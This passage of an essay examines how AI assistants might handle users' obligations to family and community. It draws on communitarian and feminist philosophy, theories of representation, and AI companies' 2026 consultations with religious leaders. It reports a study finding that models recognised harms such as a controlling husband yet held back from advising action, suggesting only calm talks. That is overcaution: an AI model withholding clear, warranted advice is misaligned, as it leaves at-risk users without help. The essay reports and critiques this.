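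But a belief about a duty can be wrong in ways that a preference can't. Someone who prefers the sea to the mountains has made no mistake for an assistant to point out. If the eldest says they owe no help because the parents have savings, the assistant can ask how long the savings would pay for a carer, and if the answer is four months, that reason fails. If the eldest says a promise to the sister no longer counts, the assistant can ask whether she has agreed. In both cases, whether the eldest is right depends on something besides what they want. Taylor made the same point about the claims on Sartre's young man.

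The critic is right about an assistant that converts "I owe them a lot" into a score of eight out of ten, or that accepts whatever the user says first. Edelman and colleagues argue that follow-up questions only postpone the problem if a model has no representation of what an adequate answer would contain. To ask good questions, the assistant needs some representation of an obligation, including who has the claim and who could waive it. Training could also bias the questions. If raters favour those that excuse the user from an obligation, the assistant may learn to question reasons for staying but not reasons for leaving.

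Suppose the eldest answers every question carefully and still concludes that they owe their parents nothing. The assistant could say that it disagrees, because the parents need help and nobody else seems able to give them enough, and then leave the decision to the eldest. MacIntyre might find this too weak. But an aunt who thought the eldest was wrong could not do much more than say so either, although, unlike the assistant, she would have met the parents.

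## What if a user's community treats them badly or they disagree with it?

The relatives who tell the eldest child to stay are at least pointing to a real need, because the parents are struggling. Two other users in Jeripity Venkata's audit face pressure that is much harder to defend. One is a woman six months into her marriage whose husband, backed by both families, expects her to leave a career she spent years building and look after the household. He says a working wife creates tension in the family. The other user has had severe anxiety and low mood for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended a therapist. The family says these problems are not real, that strong people handle them alone, and that outside help will shame everyone if people find out.

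### What respect would require

An assistant that simply deferred to the wife's community would tell her to resign. A gentler assistant might help her explain herself to her in-laws or suggest part-time work. But that still treats her job as something for two families to negotiate, and nobody has proposed that her husband give up his job.

Adding up everyone's preferences doesn't help her either. Suppose her job is worth 10 points to her, and her working makes each of eight relatives 2 points less comfortable. Their total of 16 outweighs her 10, and each additional relative who disapproves widens the gap. Their discomfort counts in full, whether or not her job is any of their business.

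Part of what the second user's family says is factually wrong, since severe anxiety is real and a doctor has advised treatment. But their fear of shame may be well founded, because neighbours do gossip. An assistant could take that fear seriously without giving in to it by explaining that therapists keep what adult patients tell them confidential, with a few exceptions such as serious danger. The user could then get help without the neighbours knowing. The wife doesn't have a similar option, because she can't go to work in secret.

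### Communities people find and communities they choose

The main moral objection to communitarian advice is that the people who control someone's money, movements or marriage are often their own family, who appeal to loyalty to keep that control. Someone who asks an assistant for an outside view could get the family's demand repeated more gently. The advice would also defer most to the attachments of the people who had been harmed most deeply. A woman whose parents raised her to believe that obeying her husband is who she is has a constitutive attachment in Sandel's sense, and it may be stronger than that of a woman who argues with her in-laws every week.

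In *Feminism and modern friendship*, Friedman (1989) raised a version of this objection against Sandel and MacIntyre. She agreed that people become who they are through relationships. But the communities communitarians often cite, such as families, neighbourhoods and nations, have often exploited women and shut out people who did not fit. A community's demands on someone are not necessarily legitimate just because it shaped them.

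Friedman contrasted these communities of place with communities of choice, such as friendships and the groups people join as adults. Someone who is odd by their home town's standards may find support in a city after getting none at home. She wanted chosen communities to supplement the ones people are born into, and did not expect them always to replace those. On her account, the wife's colleagues and old friends are also her community. An assistant that uses "your community" to mean only her in-laws unintentionally sides with them.

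*Some Problems with Communities of Choice* objects that the phrase "communities of choice" combines conflicting ideas, since "community" refers to something that comes before people's choices and "choice" to a way of getting beyond it. It also objects that Friedman's contrast makes communities of place sound as if they carried on without their members' choices. That seems right, since a daughter-in-law who cooks for the family festival every year knowingly helps keep it going. But this supports Friedman's practical point, because people who keep a custom going can also change their part in it.

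### Women within minority cultures

In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1998) asked who bears the burden of a culture's survival. She argued against special rights for minority groups, including rights that liberals such as Kymlicka defended. Kymlicka held that people need a secure culture to develop self-respect and have meaningful options. Okin replied that a person's place within the culture matters at least as much, since a girl can belong to a flourishing culture that teaches her she is worth less than her brother.

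Okin explains why the harm tends to fall on women. Marriage, children and the running of the home are central to most cultures, and home is where adults pass the culture on. So protecting "cultural practices" usually affects women's lives more than men's. Much of the control over women is also informal, so a law guaranteeing equal rights may have no effect on it. She cites Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant students at a California high school. The boys tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, whereas the girls had to find a way between them while their families expected them to preserve the old one.

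Okin thought communitarian claims for group rights were even more likely than liberal ones to conflict with feminism, because the liberal arguments at least start from individuals' well-being. She also complained that communitarians are often vague about what a community is and what should happen when different levels of community make conflicting claims. The wife belongs to a marriage, two families, a profession and a country, and these groups may disagree about whether she should work.

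Critics objected more to Okin's remedies than to her diagnosis. She wrote that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture gradually died out or, preferably, changed. She also wanted negotiations over group rights to include younger women, whom the group's leaders had not co-opted. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replied that this "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'", and that liberal values are not foreign to formerly colonised peoples. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, asked who would carry out the reform, and pointed out that in Israel it would mean a mostly Jewish legislature rewriting Muslim family law.

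An American company that used its assistant to try to reform Bangladeshi families would deserve the same suspicion. But the wife asked for advice about her own job, and the assistant can help her keep it without having a policy on her culture. Refusing to help would favor her husband, who already has two families on his side.

### Is it enough to be free to leave?

Political theorists disagree about how much a liberal state should ask of the communities within it. According to Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, some ask only for basic civility, Chandran Kukathas also asks that dissenters be able to leave, and Kymlicka wants groups to respect liberties and sexual equality among their own members.

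Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, examines Kukathas's view, the boldest defence of leaving as a remedy. Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another. Each may live by its own rules, however illiberal, but must let its members leave, which is their only fundamental right. The view is attractive because no outsider has to judge whether a way of life is good. It would also suit an assistant that wanted to avoid trouble, since the assistant could just remind every user that they are free to leave.

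Fagan answers that having a right to leave differs from being able to use it, and he describes three kinds of constraint:

- The community may forbid an option. Fagan's example is a person whose community prohibits treatment for an illness that is not fatal, and who must go without it or face ostracism. The user with anxiety is close to this position.
- The option may be open but carry a heavy penalty, as when a woman who refuses an arranged marriage loses her home and family.
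- Taking the option may mean becoming, in her own eyes, a different person.

For the last of these, Fagan relies on Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu women in the Netherlands, who had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else. Those whose husbands abused them had often grown up believing that a wife must obey and that marriage makes a woman an adult, and their parents would be ashamed to take them back. Fagan also quotes a woman from another study who killed her husband after ten years of abuse and who called her culture "like blood coursing through every vein in my body".

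Fagan suggests that such upbringings can stop women from seeing any alternative. The woman he quotes doesn't quite fit this, because in the same passage she calls the family honour she had to uphold "false". She could criticise the culture that had formed her, but she seems to have had nowhere to go. Still, Fagan is right that Sandel's account of the self makes a bare right to leave look weaker. If some ties are part of who people are, breaking them is a greater loss than cancelling a membership, so a communitarian has a particular reason to worry about anyone who can escape mistreatment only by leaving.

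The material consequences of leaving can be just as serious. The legal scholar Zalman Rothschild finds a right to exit religion in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling early. But he argues from schools and custody disputes in New York's Hasidic community that the ability to leave can be illusory in practice, for instance when a parent who leaves might lose their children. Mazie, writing about the Amish, thinks people who want the state to leave groups alone underestimate what a meaningful right to exit requires, while people who want everyone to be able to choose underestimate how much the state would have to interfere to make that possible.

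Neither user in the audit has asked how to leave. The wife wants to stay married and keep her job, and the other user wants to see a therapist and apparently remain part of the family. An assistant that offers them only obedience or departure has accepted the family's view that those are the only options.

### Arguing from inside

MacIntyre held that a tradition is an argument. If so, the husband does not speak for it just by repeating what his family has always done, and the wife can take part in it too. She could ask what the rule about working wives is for. It may be meant to ensure that someone cares for children, but the couple may not have any yet, and her husband could share the work when they do.

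Michael Walzer developed this kind of criticism in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). He thought good critics usually appeal to values their hearers already claim to hold. His model was the prophet Amos, who told people who kept every religious festival that they were cheating the poor in defiance of their own covenant with God. Walzer contrasted him with Jonah, a stranger who walked into Nineveh and announced its destruction. (In the Bible, though, Nineveh repents at once, while a priest tells Amos to go away.)

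The user with anxiety could argue as Amos did, by pointing out that if the family would take a relative with a broken leg to hospital, they already believe in looking after the sick. In his reply to Okin, Parekh gives the real example of some Muslim girls in Europe who wear headscarves partly to reassure conservative parents about the schools they attend. They are using a tradition's resources to change it as well as preserve it.

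In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin objected that Walzer relied too much on a society's shared values. She argued that where one group dominates another, the weaker group may have absorbed the stronger group's beliefs, or may disagree without being heard. Her 1998 article notes that male elites often defend violations of women's rights by saying, "But this is our culture." Arguing from within a community's values is a good way to persuade a family, but it takes time and energy that someone with severe anxiety may not have. The user should not have to win that argument before seeing a therapist.

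### Menkiti and Gyekye

African philosophers have debated how far a community's claims extend without starting from American liberalism. In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that nobody is born a full person. People become persons gradually, by growing into their community's life and meeting its obligations, and they can fail to become one. In his view, the community comes before the individual, and people's duties to it take priority over any rights they have.

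The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye called this view radical and defended a moderate communitarianism, first in a 1992 essay and later in *Tradition and Modernity* (1997). He accepted that people are social by nature and owe one another a great deal, but he thought the community only partly makes a person. People can also reason, judge and choose, so they can question what their community asks of them. He found support in Akan proverbs, one of which compares a clan to a group of trees that look like a single mass from far away but stand separately when seen up close. Another says that all human beings are children of God, which Gyekye took as a basis for individual dignity and rights.

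Menkiti was describing duties to a community rather than to a husband, so his view does not imply that the wife must obey hers. But it gives her little basis for objecting if the community does expect wives to stay at home. Gyekye's view gives her a stronger basis, because it treats her ability to judge the expectation as part of what makes her a person. He did not treat rights as absolute, though, and allowed that a community's vital interests could sometimes override them. Critics such as Bernard Matolino have argued that this leaves him closer to Menkiti than he admits. The difference still matters here, because the case for counting "tension in the family" as a vital interest is weak.

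### When the community says "leave"

The communities described so far have asked people to put up with things. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) instead studies the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, where strangers vote on one another's advice and the answer with the most votes is often to end the relationship.

He collected 11,565 posts from October 2025 to January 2026, each with at least one substantial upvoted comment. He gave the text of each post, without instructions, to four models, one each from OpenAI, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek, and compared their replies with the top-voted comment. His main measure, the "leave ratio", was the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "run", divided by the total number of those words and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise". He also picked out 153 posts on which at least 70% of the comments used the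 language of leaving. Many of these posts described controlling behaviour or infidelity.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the commenters did, but were much less likely to follow them with advice to act. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter told her that she was allowed to have friends and should start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration "completely understandable" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, which could be dangerous with a husband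 like that, and perhaps couples counselling.

Van Nuenen calls this pattern recognition without authorization, meaning the models identify harm but don't give people permission to act on it. He suspects safety training is the cause but can't rule out others. Asking the models to write like the forum's commenters narrowed the gap in advice to leave by 38%, so at least part of their caution was a default that prompting could change.

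He also argues that the models apply a ceiling to their advice however clear the case is, because the gap between them and the commenters was widest on the high-consensus posts. His figures suggest that the models did respond to the clearer cases, but about half as strongly as the commenters. Their average ratio rose from about 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the high-consensus ones, roughly half the human figure both times. He also chose those 153 posts for the commenters' language of leaving, which guaranteed a high human score.

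The ratio measures vocabulary, not how many replies recommended leaving. As he describes the method, "don't leave yet" would count towards leaving, and "communicate your exit plan to a friend" would count towards staying. However, two people compared 50 pairs of replies and found the human one more focused on leaving in most cases. All four models were cheap rather than the best available, and none came from Anthropic.

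Van Nuenen doesn't present the forum as a model. Its members hear one side, never learn what happened next, and tend to assume that the poster is able to leave. They also agree with one another most readily when a story follows a familiar pattern. Posts about family conflict or cultural differences, which the wife's might resemble, made up a much smaller share of the high-consensus cases than of the whole collection. In one post, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups said that her boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. The top comment began "Girl run!!!", which may have been good advice or an overreaction.

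The study does undermine the idea that respecting communities means urging patience. If the wife also belonged to this forum, one of her communities would tell her to resign and another would tell her to pack her bags and leave. An assistant that recommended a calm talk with her husband would be following neither community's advice.

### What one conversation can reveal

An assistant can learn from a single conversation what the user wants, what they say their relatives did, and whether they mention fear, threats or money. It can't check any of this. It also can't infer much from silence, because people who live under someone's control may not think of it as control, or may be writing on a phone that someone else reads.

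It helps to ask the user what would happen if they said no. Someone who declines an ordinary duty may hurt or anger their relatives, but they can still refuse. Coercion makes refusing too dangerous or damaging, through threats or control over things the person needs. If the eldest child answers that an aunt would sulk for a year, that is ordinary family pressure. If an uncle has taken the eldest's passport, the problem is coercion rather than filial duty. Many answers will fall in between, since a family that stops speaking to someone has threatened no violence but may have taken away nearly everyone they know.

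When the assistant can't tell which it is dealing with, it should look for advice that is sound either way. The wife should not resign while she is undecided, because a job is easier to keep than to get back. Her own income will help if her husband is controlling and will do little harm if he is merely old-fashioned. The user with anxiety should see the therapist. If they are an adult, the assistant can tell them directly that they don't need the family's permission, the kind of authorization van Nuenen found missing. But the prompt doesn't give the user's age, and a 15-year-old might need to know about local consent rules or a school counsellor.

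The assistant should also be slow to suggest taking the question to the family. That is good advice for siblings who share the care of their parents, but it could expose a frightened wife to retaliation. The assistant should first ask whether she feels safe and whether anyone else can read the conversation, as they might on a shared household assistant. These questions may seem insulting to someone whose husband is only stubborn, but an awkward moment is better than missing real danger. Asking also keeps the assistant from calling him an abuser on the strength of one message, which would be a more serious mistake than asking an awkward question.

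If she says he would grumble and get over it, the assistant can help her work out what to say to him. If she says he would take her bank card, it should stop helping her persuade him and instead help her contact a domestic abuse service, a lawyer or a friend from a phone he can't check.

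## Who could speak for a community?

In the audit's dilemma, the husband has the support of both families. That could mean every relative agrees with him, or only two fathers and an aunt, while his mother and her sisters keep quiet. The eldest child's message is similarly unclear, because an assistant can't tell how many people the "community and extended family" includes.

An assistant can give weight to a community's view only if someone supplies that view. Political theorists have long asked when one person may speak for others. They mostly had parliaments in mind, but their tests also apply to relatives, religious leaders and opinion polls.

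### Appointing, dismissing and contradicting

Most discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation*, she described two formal tests. *Authorisation* is how a representative gets the position, for example by winning an election. *Accountability* is what the people represented can do afterwards, such as voting the representative out. A mayor passes both tests, but an uncle who announces that "this family looks after its own" fails both because his relatives didn't appoint him and can't dismiss him.

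Pitkin did not think these tests were enough, because a mayor can win fairly, face re-election and still neglect the town. She thought a representative should also serve people's interests and respond to their wishes, though the two can conflict. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Theorists call a representative like Burke a trustee, and one who follows voters' wishes a delegate. Neither quite suits a communitarian, because a delegate can report what members of a tradition now believe, which MacIntyre would distinguish from what is good for them, while a trustee may claim to know their good without asking them.

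The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points out that accountability can mean explaining one's actions and answering questions, not only facing punishment. She thinks this often works better than punishment when people have chosen someone who already shares their aims. A trusted rabbi or aunt is accountable more in this way than through anything like an election.

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that Pitkin took the people represented as given, but would-be representatives always portray the people they claim to represent. He divides a representative claim into five parts. The uncle is both the *maker*, who puts the claim forward, and the *subject*, who is said to stand for others. The *object* is the family as he describes it, united about the eldest's duty. The *referent* is the actual relatives, some of whom may think the eldest should go. The *audience* is the eldest,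 to whom he makes the claim. So the uncle could misdescribe the family or be the wrong person to speak for it.

Audiences can always contest such a claim by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?", which Saward calls "reading back". His example is Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election portraying the public as deeply worried about immigration. Saward thinks the result did not bear this out, though people vote for many reasons. He also warns that people who make such claims can silence those they describe by speaking in their place. But a claim can also help the people it describes, because once someone has described them as a group, they can object as a group.

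Saward's theory describes how claims work but not which ones people should accept. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, explains why that is hard to decide. If representatives shape what people want, those wants can't serve as an independent check on the representatives. Unelected representatives also have no voters to restrain them. Some theorists therefore ask whether a representative leaves people better able to act for themselves.

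A more basic difficulty with AI is that members cannot reject a claim they have not heard. Relatives can contradict the uncle at dinner. But if a company trains a model on one scholar's account of what eldest children owe, other members of that scholar's tradition may never learn that it did, and will see only the model's replies to their own questions.

### Six candidates

The political theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that anyone judging representation should ask whom it makes absent as well as whom it makes present. The table applies her question, and the question of removal, to the most likely sources of a community's view.

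| Candidate | Who is often missing | What members can do about a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy and elders | Women where only men hold office, the young, people who seldom attend | Anything from a congregational vote to nothing |
| Elected bodies | Children, non-citizens, the outvoted | Vote them out |
| Scholars | People who practise a tradition without writing about it | Very little, though other scholars can criticise them |
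| Texts | Oral traditions, people who had no chance to write | Read them differently |
| Surveys of members | Minorities within the average, people who have left | Ask for another survey |
| The user | Everyone else | Reply, if they know about the conversation |

A priest or village elder may know things no survey would record, such as how the last three families managed when an eldest child emigrated. Communities differ widely in how members can remove such a person. Many Baptist congregations hire and dismiss their own pastors. Among the Akan of Ghana, whose proverbs Gyekye drew on, the elders who install a chief can also depose him.

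Catholics have no such power over a bishop. When a group of prominent San Francisco Catholics wanted their archbishop, Salvatore Cordileone, removed in 2015, they could only ask the pope to do it. KQED reported that they objected to language he required in a handbook for high-school teachers, and to his appointing a pastor who barred girls from serving at the altar. He was still archbishop at Easter 2026, when a KQED photograph showed him baptising people in the city's cathedral.

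The archbishop might fairly reply that his job is to teach what the church holds, and that he never claimed to report what local Catholics think. An assistant could rely on him for church teaching and still be badly wrong about their views.

Elected bodies pass Pitkin's formal tests most easily, but voters usually elect them for other purposes. A council elected on a promise to mend roads has no mandate on filial duty. Singapore's parliament has legislated on the subject, but under its law the eldest child's parents may be able to claim money, and they have no claim on where the child lives.

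Scholars are the natural choice for anyone who accepts MacIntyre's view that a tradition is an argument, since they know the losing side's reasons as well as the winning side's. But universities appoint them, and not every tradition has universities. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) announces a joint project to test how AI models handle religion. The four universities involved have Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish roots. A Hindu who dislikes the test can write a critical article, but has no say in who is on the team.

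Texts still need interpreting, though they look safer because they existed before the dispute and anyone can check the quotation. "Honour your father and mother" doesn't settle whether the eldest may work abroad, and the rabbis of the Talmud disagreed even about whether a son must honour his father at his own expense or at his father's. A company that says it is relying on a text is usually relying on whoever chose the passages, the translation and the commentary. An essay on religious chatbots from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) describes how religious leaders select and organise the training data and decide what it means, and how unequal power affects that work.

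### What 55% can hide

A survey seems to avoid these problems by asking everybody. Sam Altman of OpenAI said ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (quoted in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026), and a survey is the nearest thing to that.

Suppose a community has 500 men and 500 women, and a company asks all of them whether a wife should give up her job if her husband wants her to.

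| | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| Women | 175 | 325 | 35% |
| Everyone | 550 | 450 | 55% |

The company could truthfully report that the community endorses the norm, even though the norm applies only to women and 65% of them reject it. With 375 men in favour, the norm needs the support of only 126 women to keep its majority, so another 49 women could turn against it and the company's report would still be true.

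The company might decide to count each woman's answer twice, because only women would have to obey the norm. Support then comes to 725 out of 1,500, or about 48%, and the community now rejects the norm. The company's choice of weight changed the result without anyone in the community changing their mind.

A community will also look more united in surveys if its dissenters leave or are driven out. If 100 of the women who said no move away, the next survey will show 550 of the remaining 900 people in favour, or 61%.

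The women may also disagree with one another. Suppose 130 of the 200 women over fifty said yes, but only 45 of the 300 younger women did. Most of the older women then support the norm, and they can say that they have lived by it and know what it is worth. The younger women can answer that their jobs are the ones at stake. Both points are good, and further counting can't settle which should matter more.

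It makes sense to divide the sample by sex here, but not by height, because the norm applies to one sex. Whoever designs the survey needs a moral view about whose answers matter before seeing the results. An assistant can at least show the split. Learning that most men in her community probably agree with her husband and most women don't is more useful to the wife than "55%", particularly if she had thought she was the only one who disagreed.

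### The one member in the room

A sample of a community can be divided into smaller and smaller groups until each contains one person. The user is the only member of the community who is sure to be in the conversation, and they can respond to whatever the assistant claims about it. If the assistant says that eldest children in this culture stay, a user who is the eldest can answer that their father, also an eldest child, left at nineteen.

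Users can decide which communities they belong to and what they themselves believe, but not what everyone else believes. In telling the assistant what the relatives think, the eldest also makes a representative claim, and the relatives aren't there to dispute it.

Users may also end up speaking for others without meaning to. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one, and that some of these people never find out. Suppose a woman in Delhi marks down a reply about arranged marriage because it was too long. If a company treats her rating as evidence of what Indian women want, she has become what Salkin calls an unwitting representative, even though she expressed no view on arranged marriage.

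### Anthropic's guests

AI companies consulted religious thinkers repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent people to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The Decoder reports that the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the meeting in New York and planned others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Anthropic also held its own meetings, about which more is known.

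In May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from "more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups". It did not name the groups, so a Muslim or Jain reader could not tell from the post whether anyone from their tradition had taken part.

Some of the guests have since talked to journalists or written about the meetings. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025, and dozens eventually came, according to *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times investigation that the Salt Lake Tribune republished. About 15 Christians attended a two-day summit at the end of March. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) says they came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business.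 A late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

Anthropic chose the guests, sometimes on other people's suggestions. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who runs the organisation AI and Faith, got an email. Anthropic found Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, through a friend of a friend after asking around for names. Swami Sarvapriyananda, who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, says the company called him (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*). Some guests held high office, including an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. But none of these accounts mentions a congregation or religious body electing someone to go.

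Anthropic could reply that it wanted advice and wasn't asking anyone to represent a community. In its post, it says it was looking for careful thinking about how good character forms, and was not trying to fit Claude to any one tradition's worldview. This is a reasonable answer, since a monk can know a great deal about self-deception without speaking for all Hindus.

Yet consulting people can easily turn into speaking for them. According to Salkin, one way audiences create informal representatives is by inviting someone to stand in for a group. When Olah (2026) addressed the Vatican in May, he said that leaders across faith and cultural traditions shared one conviction, that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". This is a representative claim, and a safe one, since hardly anyone hopes the technology will go badly. But starting from "if this technology is coming" leaves out believers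 who think it should not come at all.

Members of these traditions can't easily check what people said in their name. Many guests had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company kept important parts of many conversations confidential. In March the guests followed the Chatham House Rule, which let them report what people discussed but not who said it. Guests could still give an account of themselves in Mansbridge's sense. A member of Cootsona's church could ask him what he had told the company, though probably not what everyone else had told it.

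### What changed

Anthropic's post reports one concrete result. In a session on neuroscience and character formation, scholars kept returning to mentors, who can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and when Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision-making, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company had not yet worked out whether the improvement came from the reminder or just from the pause.

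The idea is promising, but it has nothing to do with how Claude advises people about their parents. Anthropic says that people from various traditions commented on Claude's constitution while it was being written, and that the later talks "might inform" future versions. It has not said which passages their comments changed.

Participants didn't always know what would come of the meetings. Green told Scientific American that people wondered what to do with the information they now had. Cootsona wrote in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens* that even if Anthropic listened to everything his organisation said, it wasn't certain what that would mean.

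The company also set much of the agenda. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, one of its two aims was to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious, and some guests thought Anthropic seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. Users' relationships did come up. The venture capitalist Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i who attended a two-day gathering in April, writes in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) that one key question was how religious traditions could help train a model to reduce loneliness. She found that Baha'i, Confucian, Christian and Sikh thought all led back to the conviction that people are made for community. Sandel could have endorsed that conviction, but it doesn't settle whether the eldest should board the plane.

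### Sullivan's good seminar and Keane's rule book

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, met with Anthropic's staff. In the Associated Press article carried by ABC News, she said they engaged with religion more rigorously than people at other technology companies she had talked to. The staff first explained their models in everyday language, and the guests then responded on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read. Sullivan compared the company's culture to that of a good college campus and called the meetings "pretty nerdy", which she meant as a compliment.

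Others agreed with her. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought the company sincerely wanted outside views, though Green said some had first suspected it of looking for political allies. Their informed accounts make it harder to dismiss the whole effort as public relations. But people who accepted an invitation and enjoyed themselves are likely to judge the event favorably, and even an excellent seminar can include the wrong people. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests in Scientific American that judging companies by their actions and incentives may be more useful than trying to work out whether executives mean what they say.

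Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the common picture of religion as a rule book from which outsiders can extract moral principles. His objection would hold even if everyone were sincere. Scholars have argued for decades that people live their religions in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways, bound up with ritual and relationships. Keane says the rule-book picture comes from religions with scriptures, in practice mostly the Abrahamic ones. A company that trains AI on extracted principles therefore risks favouring those traditions and distorting others whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

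A scholar could state the rule that children must care for their parents but might miss how the eldest's family applies it. The relatives may know that everyone excused a cousin who sent money and came home for the funerals, and that nobody excused his brother, who sent more but never phoned. MacIntyre would expect the relatives to know more, since people learn the standards of a practice by taking part in it.

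Keane's objection can be taken too far. Religious people often extract principles themselves, in catechisms and in advice to grandchildren, and an assistant that communicates in words can hardly offer a ritual instead. The objection is strongest against averaging everyone's principles, and Cootsona gives a good example. Anthropic's staff told the March group about an earlier discussion of users in despair. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind such a person that they are a child of God and can always repent and return. A Buddhist thinker had said that the trouble was attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could. An assistant could offer whichever view the user finds helpful, but a compromise between having a soul and not having one would give the user little to believe.

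The objection is weaker against Anthropic's interest in how character forms, because that question concerns practice as well as rules. But a company that recruits mainly scholars and clergy will still hear most from traditions that produce many of them.

### The "highest level"

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Pope Leo XIV asked what powerful institutions owe to smaller ones. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

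Sections 58 to 72 concern the common good and who should make which decisions. Leo holds that the common good is more than a sum of individual benefits. A summary published by Catholic Climate Covenant (2026) calls it "an eminently relational reality". This view is close to Taylor's argument about goods that people can have only together, such as a family's Sunday meal.

Leo then turns to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people they affect, with higher levels supporting lower ones. Pius XI set out its classic form in 1931, when the obvious danger was a state that took over the work of families, parishes and trade unions. Leo argues that technology companies are now the "highest level", and that local bodies should have a say. On this view, a company that shapes the advice millions of people get about their parents has taken on some of a government's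 responsibilities without being elected.

In the eldest's case, the siblings would decide who drives to the hospital, and the town or health service would organise carers. The company would help both without taking over from either. For example, its assistant might explain which home-care services exist and how to apply. The part of the principle that calls for support matters here, because the siblings can't manage alone and leaving everything to the family would mean abandoning them.

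Leo also insists that individuals matter. According to Catholic Climate Covenant's summary, the encyclical grounds human rights in a dignity that belongs to everyone "simply by virtue of their existence", so rights are not favours from the powerful. The husband therefore can't use subsidiarity to let the two families decide about his wife's career, since she is closer to that decision than they are.

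There are many local bodies between the person and the company, and they disagree. A parish council may want an assistant to encourage people to care for their parents at home. A women's group in the same parish, whose members do most of that caring, may want it to mention paid carers first. Both groups are local and well informed. Under subsidiarity both should be heard, but the principle doesn't determine whose view should prevail. The Catholic Church can refer such a dispute to the bishop and finally the pope, though the result may disappoint local people, as it did the San Francisco petitioners. A town with six denominations and a mosque has no shared authority to settle it. If the company decides, it makes the decision at the highest level, when Leo wanted the lower levels to be involved.

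A company can also stop consulting a community that it disagrees with. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah considered withdrawing Anthropic from the event after reading Leo's position on AI, though he went in the end. A community such as a parish can't dismiss the company. Its members can stop using the assistant, but that won't help much if their children and employers keep using it.

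Scientific American quotes Leo as wanting AI freed from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", and he objects to algorithmic power that companies impose from above without openness. Confidential talks with guests the company picked fall well short of what he wants, however good the talks were. A company could get closer by publishing whom it asked, what they said and what it changed as a result, so that community members could read what others had claimed on their behalf. Its assistant could also attribute views more precisely. "The parish council recommends this and the women's group disagrees" is more honest than "Catholics believe", and a user can ask either group what it meant.

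The company would still have to decide which groups to list, and people claiming to represent groups that have no members would soon apply.

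## What happens when a community builds its own assistant?

A community that doubts a large company will describe it fairly could build its own assistant. Several such assistants now exist, most of them built by entrepreneurs who belong to the community but were not elected by its members.

Many of these assistants work by retrieval. The maker collects documents and divides them into passages. When a user asks a question, software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them. The maker therefore chooses the sources, but the model's earlier training still affects how it interprets the passages and what it adds when they don't cover the question.

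### A Catholic library and its owner

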